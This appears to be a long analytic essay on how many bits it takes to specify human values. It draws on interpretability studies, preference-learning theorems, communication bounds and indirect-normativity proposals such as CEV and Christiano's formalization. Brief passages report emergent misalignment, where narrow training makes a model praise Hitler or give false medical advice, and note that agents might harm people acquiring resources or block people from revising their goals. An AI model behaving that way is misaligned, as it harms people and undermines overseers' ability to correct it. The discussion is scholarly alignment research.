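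At ten bits per weight, as assumed earlier, a hundred weights take 1,000 bits. But the smaller model that defines the directions has around two billion weights of its own, so the 1,000-bit description works only for a reader who already has that model.

Zarncke's other experimental source is Chaudhury's *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which compared the base version of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Chaudhury ran 80 pairs of answers from a dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour through both models, and copied one layer's internal activity from the trained model into the base model. Copying from the middle layers shifted the base model's probabilities most strongly towards the answer that annotators preferred. Copying only four components of that activity had about the same average effect as a full copy (161.6 against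 160.3).

The result is suggestive but weak. It covers one pair of models and a small sample, and Chaudhury acknowledges that other architectures or more varied prompts might give different results. Chaudhury gives the four components' share of variance as about 15 percent in the text but 98.6 percent in a table. A regression meant to identify the important layers kept only one of sixteen, and that layer's coefficient was negative, meaning that larger differences between the models there went with smaller gains. The four components also describe the trained model's activity as a whole, so they could carry the effect without compactly describing what the training changed.

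Later work suggests that such directions may not be basic units. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes the preference representations its probes find as superposed, meaning that several concepts overlap in the same numbers. It uses a *sparse autoencoder* to separate them. This is a network trained to rewrite each list of numbers as a combination of about 64 entries from a dictionary of 4,096.

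### Readable features and written principles

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used the same technique to find features that people can understand. They studied seven datasets of annotators' choices between two answers, excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers. It had only 32 features, of which an average of four were active per pair. A language model then described each feature in words, for example "uses emojis". Larger dictionaries of features gave more redundancy and hardly improved predictions of the annotators' choices.

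Predictions from the readable features had an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of its improvement over chance. Across five of the collections, 47 features had a statistically significant effect on choices, or about nine per collection. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of this work, likewise found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

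A few features predict the judgements in each collection, but the features differ between collections. On LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In a collection gathered to train helpful and harmless assistants, annotators preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. Reddit users liked slang and jokes, while annotators in two other collections disliked them. Describing preferences in every setting would take more than nine features, or a rule for how their weights depend on the setting.

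Even the reward model was far from perfect at predicting choices. Some of the error must be noise, since annotators are careless or change their minds. But Movva and colleagues predicted choices better when they gave each annotator separate weights, so some of what looks random in pooled data is stable individual preference. The experiment doesn't determine how much of the remaining error is noise and how much is preference, a question Manheim's essay also left open about taste in food.

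Written principles are another short way to describe judgements. In *constitutional AI*, developers train a chatbot on feedback from a model that applies a written list of principles. Zarncke suggests that low-dimensional values could explain why this works better than expected. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, deriving principles from choices. A language model proposed principles to explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merged similar principles, tested each against the data, and kept those that best helped a model reproduce the choices.

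At the earlier estimate of one bit per character of English, a principle of that length takes about 30 bits, so five take about 150. Findeis and colleagues extracted such lists from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 new ones. On ordinary human preferences, a model given a list of principles did about as well as the same model told only to pick the better answer. The principles added almost nothing here because the model could already predict human preferences well.

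Findeis and colleagues reversed every human choice to test whether a list of principles could tell the model something it didn't already assume. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices only 27 percent of the time by default and 66 percent with a list. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same lists, did no better than chance. A single bit telling GPT-4o to choose the opposite of its default would have worked better than the list, giving about 73 percent agreement. The number of bits needed therefore depends heavily on the model that uses them. Findeis and colleagues call their principles a "lossy" and non-unique compression, and say that the model has room to interpret them.

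### One direction for good and evil

A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* pointed to emergent misalignment as further evidence that values are simple. Researchers found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing faulty code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, such as giving false medical advice or praising Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control this change. The commenter inferred that a model's understanding of morality depends on an extremely small part of that activity, which presumably reflects the structure of morality in its training text. If so, training a model to behave well in many respects might also make it behave well in others.

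This is reasonable evidence that different kinds of bad behaviour are linked in what models learn. If they were unrelated, we wouldn't expect training a model on faulty code to affect its medical advice. One number can therefore predict many moral judgements, at least the easy ones. But a scale that separates sound medical advice from praise for Hitler may not help us decide whether ten trillion happy people are better than ten billion.

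This argument prompted the elephant objection, that a single direction conveys a concept only to a network that already represents it. The same commenter added that the number of such directions isn't the dimension that determines how many examples a mind needs to learn about goodness in the first place. Training on faulty code may need to change very little in a model that already has a concept of bad behaviour, but a model without the concept would have to learn it from much more varied data.

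The reply's author conceded that the direction doesn't contain the concept, and proposed that the content lies in the weights the direction acts on, which connect goodness to everything else the model represents. This content could be large, but it has to fit inside the model. Some of these models have only eight billion weights, which take up eight gigabytes at eight bits each. Most of that space must go to other things, so a decent approximation of goodness fits in less than eight gigabytes.

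That limit is valid but very loose. Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, about ten times the capacity of one copy of the genome and sixty times Landauer's estimate of human memory. If one percent of the weights dealt with goodness, they would still take up 80 megabytes. Much of this would presumably be facts, such as which doses of a medicine are dangerous, so the information about values could be far smaller. The reply suggested measuring what fraction of a model's weights deals with a given concept, which would estimate the concept's description length and be more informative than counting directions.

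The reply also described a hypothetical principal component analysis of all possible actions, scored by how good people think they are. The first component would be a general sense of goodness, and later ones would capture increasingly subtle disagreements about it. Its author expected fewer than ten components to explain most of the variation. Nobody in the discussion offered data on this. Another participant accepted that each dimension could still have a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

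### From chatbot answers to whole futures

All of these experiments concern text a person can read in about a minute, while the low-information argument is about which futures people prefer. Some choices between answers do reflect moral views. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, annotators preferred answers that engaged with questions about abortion and disliked answers that asserted definite opinions. But many of the strongest features concern how a chatbot should talk. For example, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning on LMArena by 19 percentage points, and that preference is of little use in specifying a utopia.

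Even features that look like values can be misleading. In the Community Alignment collection, emphasising sustainable and eco-friendly options lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Someone who asks for a hotel near the beach may care about the oceans and still not want a paragraph about them. An annotator's choice shows which answer was more useful for that request, and inferring a preference about the world from it requires further assumptions.

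A dataset can also reveal preferences only about features that differ between the answers. Movva and colleagues call these *measurable preferences*. If both answers in every pair are secular, the choices can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional values, however many annotators take part. In two of their datasets, people followed the same instruction to begin conversations about values. In one, the answers came from 21 models and varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. The other asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and those varied in what they recommended. The features that the analysis found depended on how researchers had produced the answers.

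A few features may therefore predict people's judgements because the options differ in only a few ways. Suppose people care a hundred times more about breathable air than about bells, and a researcher asks them to compare 10,000 pairs of towns. The two towns differ in whether they have bells in half the pairs, but differ in whether they have breathable air in only one pair. A model that ignores air will get at most one extra choice wrong, so any method that looks for the best short list of predictors will drop air. Comparisons of chatbot answers similarly leave out most of what could vary between futures, because nearly everything people rely on is the same whichever answer they pick.

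Researchers could show people descriptions of two future civilisations and record which they prefer. If a few features still predicted the answers when the descriptions varied widely, that would be much better evidence for the low-information argument than anything from chatbots. But a person who has to pick one of two answers will choose even when she has no preference. If the woman with the obedient agent picks ten trillion people over ten billion on a whim, the dataset will contain the same single bit as if she had thought about it for years. Asking her again later, with the options in reverse order and more time to think, would help distinguish a settled preference from an arbitrary choice.

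## What a finite set of stated preferences settles

Suppose the woman with the obedient agent compares futures two at a time and reports only her settled preferences. The result is a finite list of statements of the form "A is better than B", and her agent has to use it to choose among futures that aren't on the list. How much the list determines depends partly on its length, but mostly on what the agent assumes about preferences in general.

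### Counting the answers

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so n answers can distinguish at most 2^n possibilities. If the agent starts with 2^K candidate utility functions, a questionnaire needs at least K questions to guarantee identifying the right one.

A good questionnaire can get very close to this limit. With three weighted features and no ties, a person could rank the eight towns in 96 ways. Six answers can distinguish only 64 rankings, so the agent needs at least seven. Seven are enough. Three questions establish whether the person likes or dislikes the sea, size and bells. Up to three more put these features in order of importance. For example, if she likes both the sea and bells, the agent can offer her a choice between a silent town by the sea and an inland town with bells. The last question is whether the most important feature outweighs the other two together. If she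 could rank the towns in any order at all, the agent would need at least 16 answers.

Errors raise these numbers. If a random quarter of her answers are wrong, each one carries at most

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits.

Ten weighted features allow at most about 2^116 rankings. Picking one out of that many would take at least 116 perfect answers, or about 615 answers with this error rate.

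These minimums assume that every question splits the remaining candidates about evenly, but the questions in a long list may not. Suppose the agent wants to know whether she cares about total or average well-being. If the two futures in every pair have the same population, both theories rank every pair the same way, so a million answers wouldn't help. If those two theories are the only candidates, a single choice between ten billion people at level 8 and ten trillion at level 5 would settle it.

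### What follows from the list alone

If she says that A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C by transitivity. The list settles nothing beyond its own statements and what follows from such chains. Suppose no chain connects two futures, D and E. The agent can add "D is better than E" to the list without creating a cycle, and it can equally well add the reverse. Any list without cycles extends to a complete ranking, so some complete ranking fits everything she said and puts D first, while another fits just as well and puts E first. (Even transitivity is an assumption about her, though a mild one.)

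Any further conclusion depends on assumptions about how the preferences are structured. Suppose a person says that a small, silent, inland town would be better by the sea, better if it were large, and better with bells. These statements rank three of the 28 pairs of towns that can be formed from these features. If the agent also assumes that each feature has a fixed weight, it can rank 19 pairs, because a town with all of another's advantages and at least one more must be better. But the assumption may be false. The shopper would rather have nothing than buns alone, but she wants a bun with her burger. An agent that inferred a fixed weight for buns from the first preference would leave the bun out.

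An agent could instead assume smoothness, meaning that nearly identical futures have nearly the same value. Or it could use a simplicity prior, which favours the shortest rule that fits. Suppose all her statements concern populations below ten billion. They might fit both "more happy people are always better" and "more happy people are better, up to ten billion". If the rule with the limit takes thirty more bits to write, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favours the unlimited rule by about a billion to one. The agent would then fill the galaxy with people, although she has never expressed a view on populations of that size.

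Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that storing human preferences as a bare list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would take up an enormous amount of space and give little or no guidance in new situations. A utility function doesn't help if it can take any form. For example, if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function that gives a value of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits her choices but predicts nothing about what she will buy next.

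### When choices converge on one preference

With enough structure, a growing list of choices determines a preference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers Bob pairs of options and records which one he takes. After each choice, she guesses a preference that fits all his choices so far. They give conditions under which her guesses converge on a single preference, however she picks among those that fit.

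Her questions must eventually include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must compare every pair of the options she uses. The space of options therefore needs a notion of closeness. She must also specify in advance a class of preferences that Bob might have. Each preference in the class must be complete and continuous, but needn't be transitive. Each must also be *locally strict*, meaning that whenever Bob finds x at least as good as y, there is a pair very close to x and y in which the first option is strictly better. The class itself must be closed, meaning that if a sequence of preferences in the class approaches some preference, that preference is in the class too.

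Local strictness rules out broad regions of indifference. Without it, Alice could explain any data by supposing that Bob is indifferent between all the options, since he has to choose one from each pair even if he prefers neither.

The theorem fails without the requirement of closure. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger ones, and Alice asks about numbers throughout this range but never about 0. She could guess that 0 is as good as 1, that value drops steeply to a minimum just above 0, and that it rises steadily from there. This guess fits all his choices as long as the minimum lies below the smallest number she has asked about. As she asks about smaller numbers, she can keep moving the minimum towards 0. In the limit, she guesses that 0 is exactly as good as every other number, and she never learns that Bob likes it least. Chambers and colleagues show that,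 whatever Bob prefers and whatever Alice asks, locally strict guesses can fit all his choices and still approach total indifference.

A similar theorem applies when Bob sometimes chooses the option he likes less. It assumes that Alice draws the options at random from the whole space, that Bob is almost never indifferent between the two he is offered, and that he is always more likely than not to choose the one he prefers. If Alice adopts the preference in her class that contradicts the fewest of his choices, her estimate converges on his true preference. She doesn't need to know how often he makes mistakes.

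The speed depends on the class. Chambers and colleagues bound the number of choices she needs by a constant times

(1/r²) × ln(1/δ),

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The quantity r is the smallest margin by which Bob's true preference predicts his choices better than any preference that differs from it by more than the error Alice will accept. If a serious rival disagrees with him on only one pair in 10,000, as when towns almost never differ in whether the air is breathable, r is at most 1/10,000 and 1/r² is at least a hundred million. The bound also requires a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of comparisons that members of the class can answer in every possible pattern. For ten weighted features this number is ten. For arbitrary rankings of infinitely many options it is infinite, and the theorem then guarantees eventual convergence without a rate.

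These conditions are reasonable for the economic choices the paper studies, such as how much to consume now and how much later, but they are much harder to meet for a utopia. Nobody can describe enough futures that every possible future is close to one of them, let alone get someone to compare all the pairs. Her answers determine her preferences in a region the questions skip only if the assumed class is narrow enough to rule out the alternatives.

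### When the list leaves something out

An agent might maximise whatever is on the list without trying to extend it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove what happens when the list omits something that people care about. In their model, a person wants more of each of the world's L attributes, which all draw on the same limited resources. She tells the agent about fewer than L of them, and it keeps raising its score on those.

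If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute it was told about, and get a higher score.

How bad this is for her depends on what she values and on how far the omitted attribute can fall. Suppose she cares about safety, s, and freedom, f, but tells the agent only about safety. The two share a budget of s + f ≤ 4, and either can be negative. She suffers harm of 2^−s + 2^−f, so losing a point of either doubles the harm from that source.

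| Safety | Freedom | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | 4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | 64.00 |

The agent helps her at first, halving the harm by the second row. After that, each additional point of safety does her more harm than good. Between the last two rows, the extra safety prevents less than 0.02 units of harm, while the lost freedom adds 60 units. She ends no worse off than she started if freedom can't fall below zero, but her welfare can fall without limit if freedom can.

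Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. If this holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete list of attributes eventually pushes utility below any given level. It is enough that, as each attribute increases, the utility gained per unit of resources falls steadily towards zero, provided that utilities and resource use add up across attributes and the resources needed to increase an attribute never fall close to zero.

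The conclusion can fail with constant returns. If her utility were 3s + f, every point of freedom she traded for safety would leave her better off, so leaving freedom off the list would do no harm. The theorem also doesn't cover attributes that use no shared resources, because the agent gains nothing by reducing them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer several remedies, one of which is for the agent to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. Any gain in the listed attributes is then a real gain. But the agent has to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, and in the example it could do nothing, because freedom already uses the whole budget.

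Alternatively, she can revise the list as the world changes. This helps only if the agent wastes no resources. An agent that can destroy resources could ruin an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain on the list, so she would have to switch it off immediately to be safe. If the agent wastes nothing, she can list the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resources and update the list before the agent has gone far. In the example, she would list safety, then stop the agent when both scores reached 2, which is the best possible outcome. With more attributes, this process can stall before reaching the best outcome. Combining both remedies does reach it, if at each step she lists the attributes with the highest and lowest returns and the agent holds all the others fixed. This guarantee assumes that utility and costs are smooth and have a suitable curvature, and that the agent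 never interferes with her ability to revise the list.

Revising the list replaces one long specification with many short ones. She never has to state her whole utility function, but she keeps supplying information about which attributes currently matter most. The theorem has mixed implications for the low-information argument. People who care about only a few things have a better chance of naming them all, but a short list doesn't protect them if they miss one.

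A list of preferences can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent whose reward is correct except for a small added reward for a state that is only useful as a step towards the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent must then take about a thousand unrewarded steps, so its average is 0.1 per step. If waiting at the intermediate state gives 5 per step, the agent will wait there forever. A woman who listed money alongside the things she wants to buy with it could get an agent that only accumulates money.

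### How much communication agreement takes

If people can't list everything in advance, they could keep talking with their agents until they agree. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, modelled this in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and revised the results in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026).

The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is actual. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case this takes at least a constant times

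M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. In words, the required communication is proportional to the number of objectives, to the square of the number of agents, and to the logarithm of the precision. Twice as many objectives need twice as many bits, and twice as many agents need four times as many. This holds even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable, but the formula supports this only when the number of objectives is astronomical. Suppose one person and one machine have to agree on 50,000 objectives, one for each concept a person might have, to within a thousandth. The formula gives about 50,000 × 4 × 10, or two million bits. If the constant is close to one, that is 250 kilobytes, which a computer can send in a moment. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if people need, say, a separate objective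 for every possible state of a complicated world, but according to the low-information argument, human preferences are not like that.

The bound is also a worst case. Nayebi proves that some objectives and beliefs require this much communication, but people and machines that already share a language and many beliefs may need far less.

A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of procedures, in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the agents build a shared set of starting beliefs before they settle the objectives. These procedures need at least a constant times M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how much the agents' beliefs differ at the start. D can be enormous, since thirty yes/no features give about a billion states. But the term containing D comes from disagreement about facts and disappears when ν is zero, so it doesn't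 measure information about values.

Nayebi shows that agents with limited computing power can miss rare states because they have to learn about each other's beliefs from samples. In the hard cases that the proof constructs, agents whose beliefs differ by one part in a million need on the order of a million samples to reconcile them. Nayebi recommends testing the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly, and reaching consensus on a small set of values, such as those that keep an AI open to human correction.

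### Pairs with no ranking

Chambers and colleagues assume that Bob has a ranking of every pair of options, which Alice tries to learn, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the person in their model a complete utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that real people's preferences are complete. They describe *preferential gaps*, pairs of options where a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

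A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. If she were indifferent between the two countries, an extra hundred euros a year in one of them would make her choose it. If she still can't choose, her preferences have a gap. A utility function can't represent that gap, because it gives each country a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate them.

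One alternative gives each outcome several numbers, one for each value, and ranks A above B only if A does at least as well on every number and better on at least one. Suppose the woman cares about both total and average well-being and has no exchange rate between them. She can't rank ten billion people at level 8 against ten trillion at level 5, because the first has the higher average and the second has the higher total. She can still rank ten trillion people at level 9 above both.

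Gaps in a person's preferences matter more when an agent has great power. The agent can discard every future that some other feasible future beats on both scores. If resources are limited, the remaining futures may range from small, rich populations to huge ones that are less well off, and she can't rank any two of them whose scores differ. So even if she has clear preferences between most pairs of futures, she may have none between the candidates for the best.

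Incomplete preferences can take more information to specify than complete ones. If any pair of the eight towns may be left unranked, the number of possible rankings rises from 40,320 to 431,723,379. Specifying one then takes up to 28.7 bits instead of 15.3, because the description also has to identify the unranked pairs. The description is short when the gaps come from a simple source, such as two criteria with no exchange rate between them.

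Ordinary preference data hide gaps in people's preferences, because people have to choose even when they have no preference. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), this can make a rational person look irrational. Suppose a woman has no preference between the options in half of a survey's pairs and tosses a coin for each of those. If she takes the survey twice, she will contradict herself on about a quarter of all the pairs. A man with complete preferences who makes random mistakes 15 percent of the time would contradict himself about as often. Asking each question ten times would help tell them apart, since he would usually give the same answer eight or nine times, while her coin-toss answers would split about evenly.

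Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons. In their model, a person first evaluates the options separately by each concept, such as beauty, health or helpfulness. She then combines these evaluations where she can, in a way that may depend on the context, and leaves some pairs unranked. Finally, she acts on the resulting ordering. If this is right, the statement "A is better than B" omits the reasons that would extend it to new cases. If someone adds "because nobody in B is free to leave", she also tells her agent something about every other future that people can't leave.

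On this account, she may fill a gap in her preferences by deciding how to trade total well-being against average well-being. But she would be creating an answer, and she might create a different one in another context. Her choice between the two populations would then be one of the open questions that the low-information argument depends on.

Partly for this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, such as the standards for a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that the standards can also lack a common measure when they conflict. An assistant that should be both honest and kind may face a case in which neither consideration outweighs the other, yet they aren't equally strong.

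## Specifying a future by pointing to people

The woman with the obedient agent can skip the list and tell the agent to do what she would want if she had thought about it properly, leaving the agent to work out what that is. Alignment researchers call this *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

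The instruction can be very short. "What these people would want after reflection" has 45 characters, which is about 45 bits at the earlier estimate of one bit per character. Picking out one person among eight billion takes another 33. The instruction can be this short because the people it refers to already contain the rest. In terms of conditional description length,

K(values | people) ≤ K(instruction) + a constant,

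where "people" stands for a full description of the people and their circumstances. Without that description, the reader has to pay for it:

K(values) ≤ K(people) + K(instruction) + a constant.

Pointing to people therefore doesn't make their preferences simpler. The pointer can be short because an agent that lives in the same world can consult the human population, just as a twenty-bit catalogue number was enough to pick out a symphony for a reader who owned the library.

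Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. The brain of someone who prefers A to B also contains the concepts and reasons behind that preference, so an agent that can study the brain has more information than one that has only the ranking.

The complexity of value thesis is compatible with this route, because it covers only an AI that takes in no further data from humans. Yudkowsky sums it up as the absence of a "simple and non-meta solution". A reply under his article lists some meta solutions, such as an AI that models what people want, or one that notices ambiguities in its examples and asks about them. The thesis rules out a short direct goal, such as maximising happiness, but not a short instruction for finding out what people value. However, Yudkowsky also writes that nobody yet knows a simple rule for deriving humans'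 true values from observations of them, so somebody still has to write the procedure that the 45 characters name.

### How much text a reader needs

In *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, estimated that builders would have to supply 10^8 to 10^12 bytes of information about human values. He reached this range by thinking of texts that would provide that information.

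| Text | Size |
|---|---|
| Genomes of humans and of enough crops to feed them, with some chemistry and climate data | about 10 gigabytes |
| A hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, sociology and ecology | 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with many pictures |
| Ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, for one species | 100 megabytes, or a gigabyte with many pictures |
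| What parents learn about raising children | about 100 megabytes |

The genomes would be enough only with almost unlimited computing power, which would let a computer simulate whole human societies and study them until it knew what people value. Dearnaley thinks the genome figure could be ten or a hundred times too high, because much DNA does nothing relevant, but it also leaves out history and social context. The bookcases are his high estimate for an AI that can't run such simulations. The zookeeping manuals are a low estimate, since keepers keep most species alive and breeding with about that much reading. For parents, he starts from a handful of good books, or ten megabytes, which can noticeably affect how well someone raises a child. He guesses that everything parents learn adds up to ten times as much.

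The high estimate is larger than the books it describes would require. Ten thousand books of a thousand pages have ten million pages, so 100 gigabytes allows 10,000 bytes per page. Compressed to one bit per character, a page of 3,000 characters takes about 375 bytes, which would reduce the text to under four gigabytes. Most of that text would also describe facts rather than preferences. The AI needs to understand that people want a cure for cancer and which trade-offs they would and wouldn't accept for it, but Dearnaley notes that it doesn't need to be told how to cure the disease.

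His estimates already assume a reader that knows a lot. Parents can raise children after reading so little because they are good at simulating other humans, so he gives the AI a language model that can predict how happy someone would be in given conditions and what they would complain about. He doesn't count the model toward his estimates, because developers will build it anyway. A commenter on the essay adds that a reader who already has a copy of the internet would need much less information, and that this lower figure is more relevant.

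Dearnaley suggests that builders could replace most of the books with a bibliography. Identifying one book in a catalogue of a hundred million takes about 27 bits, so ten thousand references take 270,000 bits, or 34 kilobytes, about three million times less than his 100 gigabytes. The AI would also need a way to connect the books to its own concepts, but he expects developers to work on this anyway, since an AI that understands human documents is more useful.

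The short lists of principles in constitutional AI already depend on their reader in this way, because "select the more polite output" is useful only to a language model that knows what politeness is.

Dearnaley's range covers only what an AI would need at the start to keep learning in the right direction. He suspects that the final model of human values, in any usable format, might be "truly vast".

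### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for such a procedure, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), is to correct all of humanity's wishes and have an AI act on the result. Yudkowsky illustrates the kind of correction he means with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A and his *volition* is box B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

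The AI starts with complete brain readouts or approximate models of the minds of the people now alive, along with everything else it knows. It computes what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It then uses its power to promote whatever the extrapolated people agree on strongly enough.

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when it depends on chance whether someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he won't want the banana if he gets it but will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI also needs less agreement to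 prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

By the end of the essay, Yudkowsky had decided that rules like these might not belong in the starting program. The program only has to work well enough to find out what program humanity would want instead, and can then rewrite or replace itself. This keeps the programmers' contribution small. Living people, he writes, "carry the seed complexity". He imagines a utility function with 245 components, and a programmer's ten commandments would capture at most ten of them.

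Yudkowsky leaves the procedure undefined. Between Fred's brain and Fred's volition, the AI does "something complicated", which he calls the *dynamic*. He points out that the name guarantees nothing, because someone could apply it to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of his leaves. He thinks the dynamic's builders would have to teach it to a generally intelligent AI, because no one could write it as an ordinary program.

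It is also unclear whose minds to include. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only from the infant might produce something that no parent would recognise. Yudkowsky would start from the whole population and let it decide how to treat such cases. He thinks starting from separate individuals would permanently fix the rules between them, whereas a collective procedure could still choose to hand power to individuals. Different starting procedures might lead to different results, which he accepts as long as each result would be good to live in. The choice of procedure might take few bits to record, but those bits would come from the programmers and could affect everything that follows.

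### A simulated person with unlimited time

The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to make the pointer exact. In *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, he defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) replaced that process with a definite computation.

The definition has two parts. The first, H, is a mathematical model of one human brain, found by searching for a model that explains a set of brain-imaging data. The second, T, is a computer with unlimited computing power. The definition describes a hypothetical simulation in which the person modeled by H uses T for as long as she likes. She can create a pleasant place to live, copy herself, or simulate worlds like Earth to find companions who can help her think. When she has finished, the simulation outputs a number,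 and the AI acts to maximize that number.

No real computer could run this simulation, but the AI only has to reason about what the result would be. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a forum discussion of the proposal, gives the example that an AI should be able to work out that a person with unlimited time to think would object to torture.

Defining T takes little text, since it can be a standard mathematical model of a computer. Nearly all the bits in Christiano's definition are brain data. Recording the strength of every connection could take tens of terabytes, although Zheng and Meister consider such figures a vast overestimate of what a brain stores. The complete definition is therefore long, even though its author writes only a small part of it. Coherent extrapolated volition has the AI look at people in the world, whereas Christiano's definition includes the data from one person's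 brain.

One participant argued that an exact definition could still be useless to the AI. A *cryptographic hash* is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from some data but practically impossible to turn back into the data. Suppose the AI is given only a hash of the brain-imaging data, with instructions to try every possible set of data until one matches. (The hash would have to be about as long as the compressed data, or the search might find the wrong set.) This defines the same brain and utility function, but an AI with realistic computing power couldn't use it to learn that the person objects to torture. The participant suspected that raw brain-imaging data might be almost as hard to use. Someone else replied that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another and borrow their methods or ask them. The first participant doubted that asking would help, because people don't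 know how to define torture formally either.

The simulated person might also come to want things the real one wouldn't endorse. Alone with an infinitely powerful computer, she could become resentful, or make herself a perfect companion and never return to the question. Early decisions about her surroundings could influence every later one. Christiano added that she would soon realise she was hypothetical, and that in her place he would probably change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If her values are partly selfish, she might instruct the AI to benefit the simulated people instead of the real ones. Until the AI has worked out what she would say, it has little to guide it except that resources are generally useful, so it might harm people while acquiring them.

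Christiano claims that, as far as he knows, the proposal was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. He doesn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

### Preferences in a world made of cells

Christiano's definition needs somebody to choose a brain first. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) removes that step. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies everyone's preferences in total. A formula that applies this view to a physical world has to determine what counts as an agent and what each agent wants.

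Oesterheld uses a *cellular automaton*, a collection of cells that each have one of a few states and change step by step according to a fixed rule. The input is the world's whole history. The formula treats the pattern on every finite set of cells, at every step, as a possible agent, which he calls a structure. For each structure it estimates the probability of every possible utility function u by Bayes' theorem:

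P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure).

P(u) is how plausible u is before we look at the structure, and could be higher for functions with shorter descriptions. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked this structure.

Suppose a structure either has no goal, with prior probability 0.9, or has the goal of keeping a certain region full, with prior probability 0.1. A chooser with no goal would pick any of a thousand structures with equal probability. If a chooser with the goal would pick this structure half the time, the probability that the structure has that goal rises from 0.1 to 0.98. If 500 structures keep the region full equally well, the chooser would pick this one only 0.2 percent of the time, and the probability rises only to 0.18. The formula therefore doesn't imply that everything has the goal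 of increasing entropy, because entropy increases whichever structure is present.

The value of a history h is then

Σ P(u | structure) × u(h),

added up over all times, all structures and all utility functions. An agent that follows the formula brings about the history with the highest total. The specification fits on one line and doesn't mention humans, so everything particular to human values has to come from the world.

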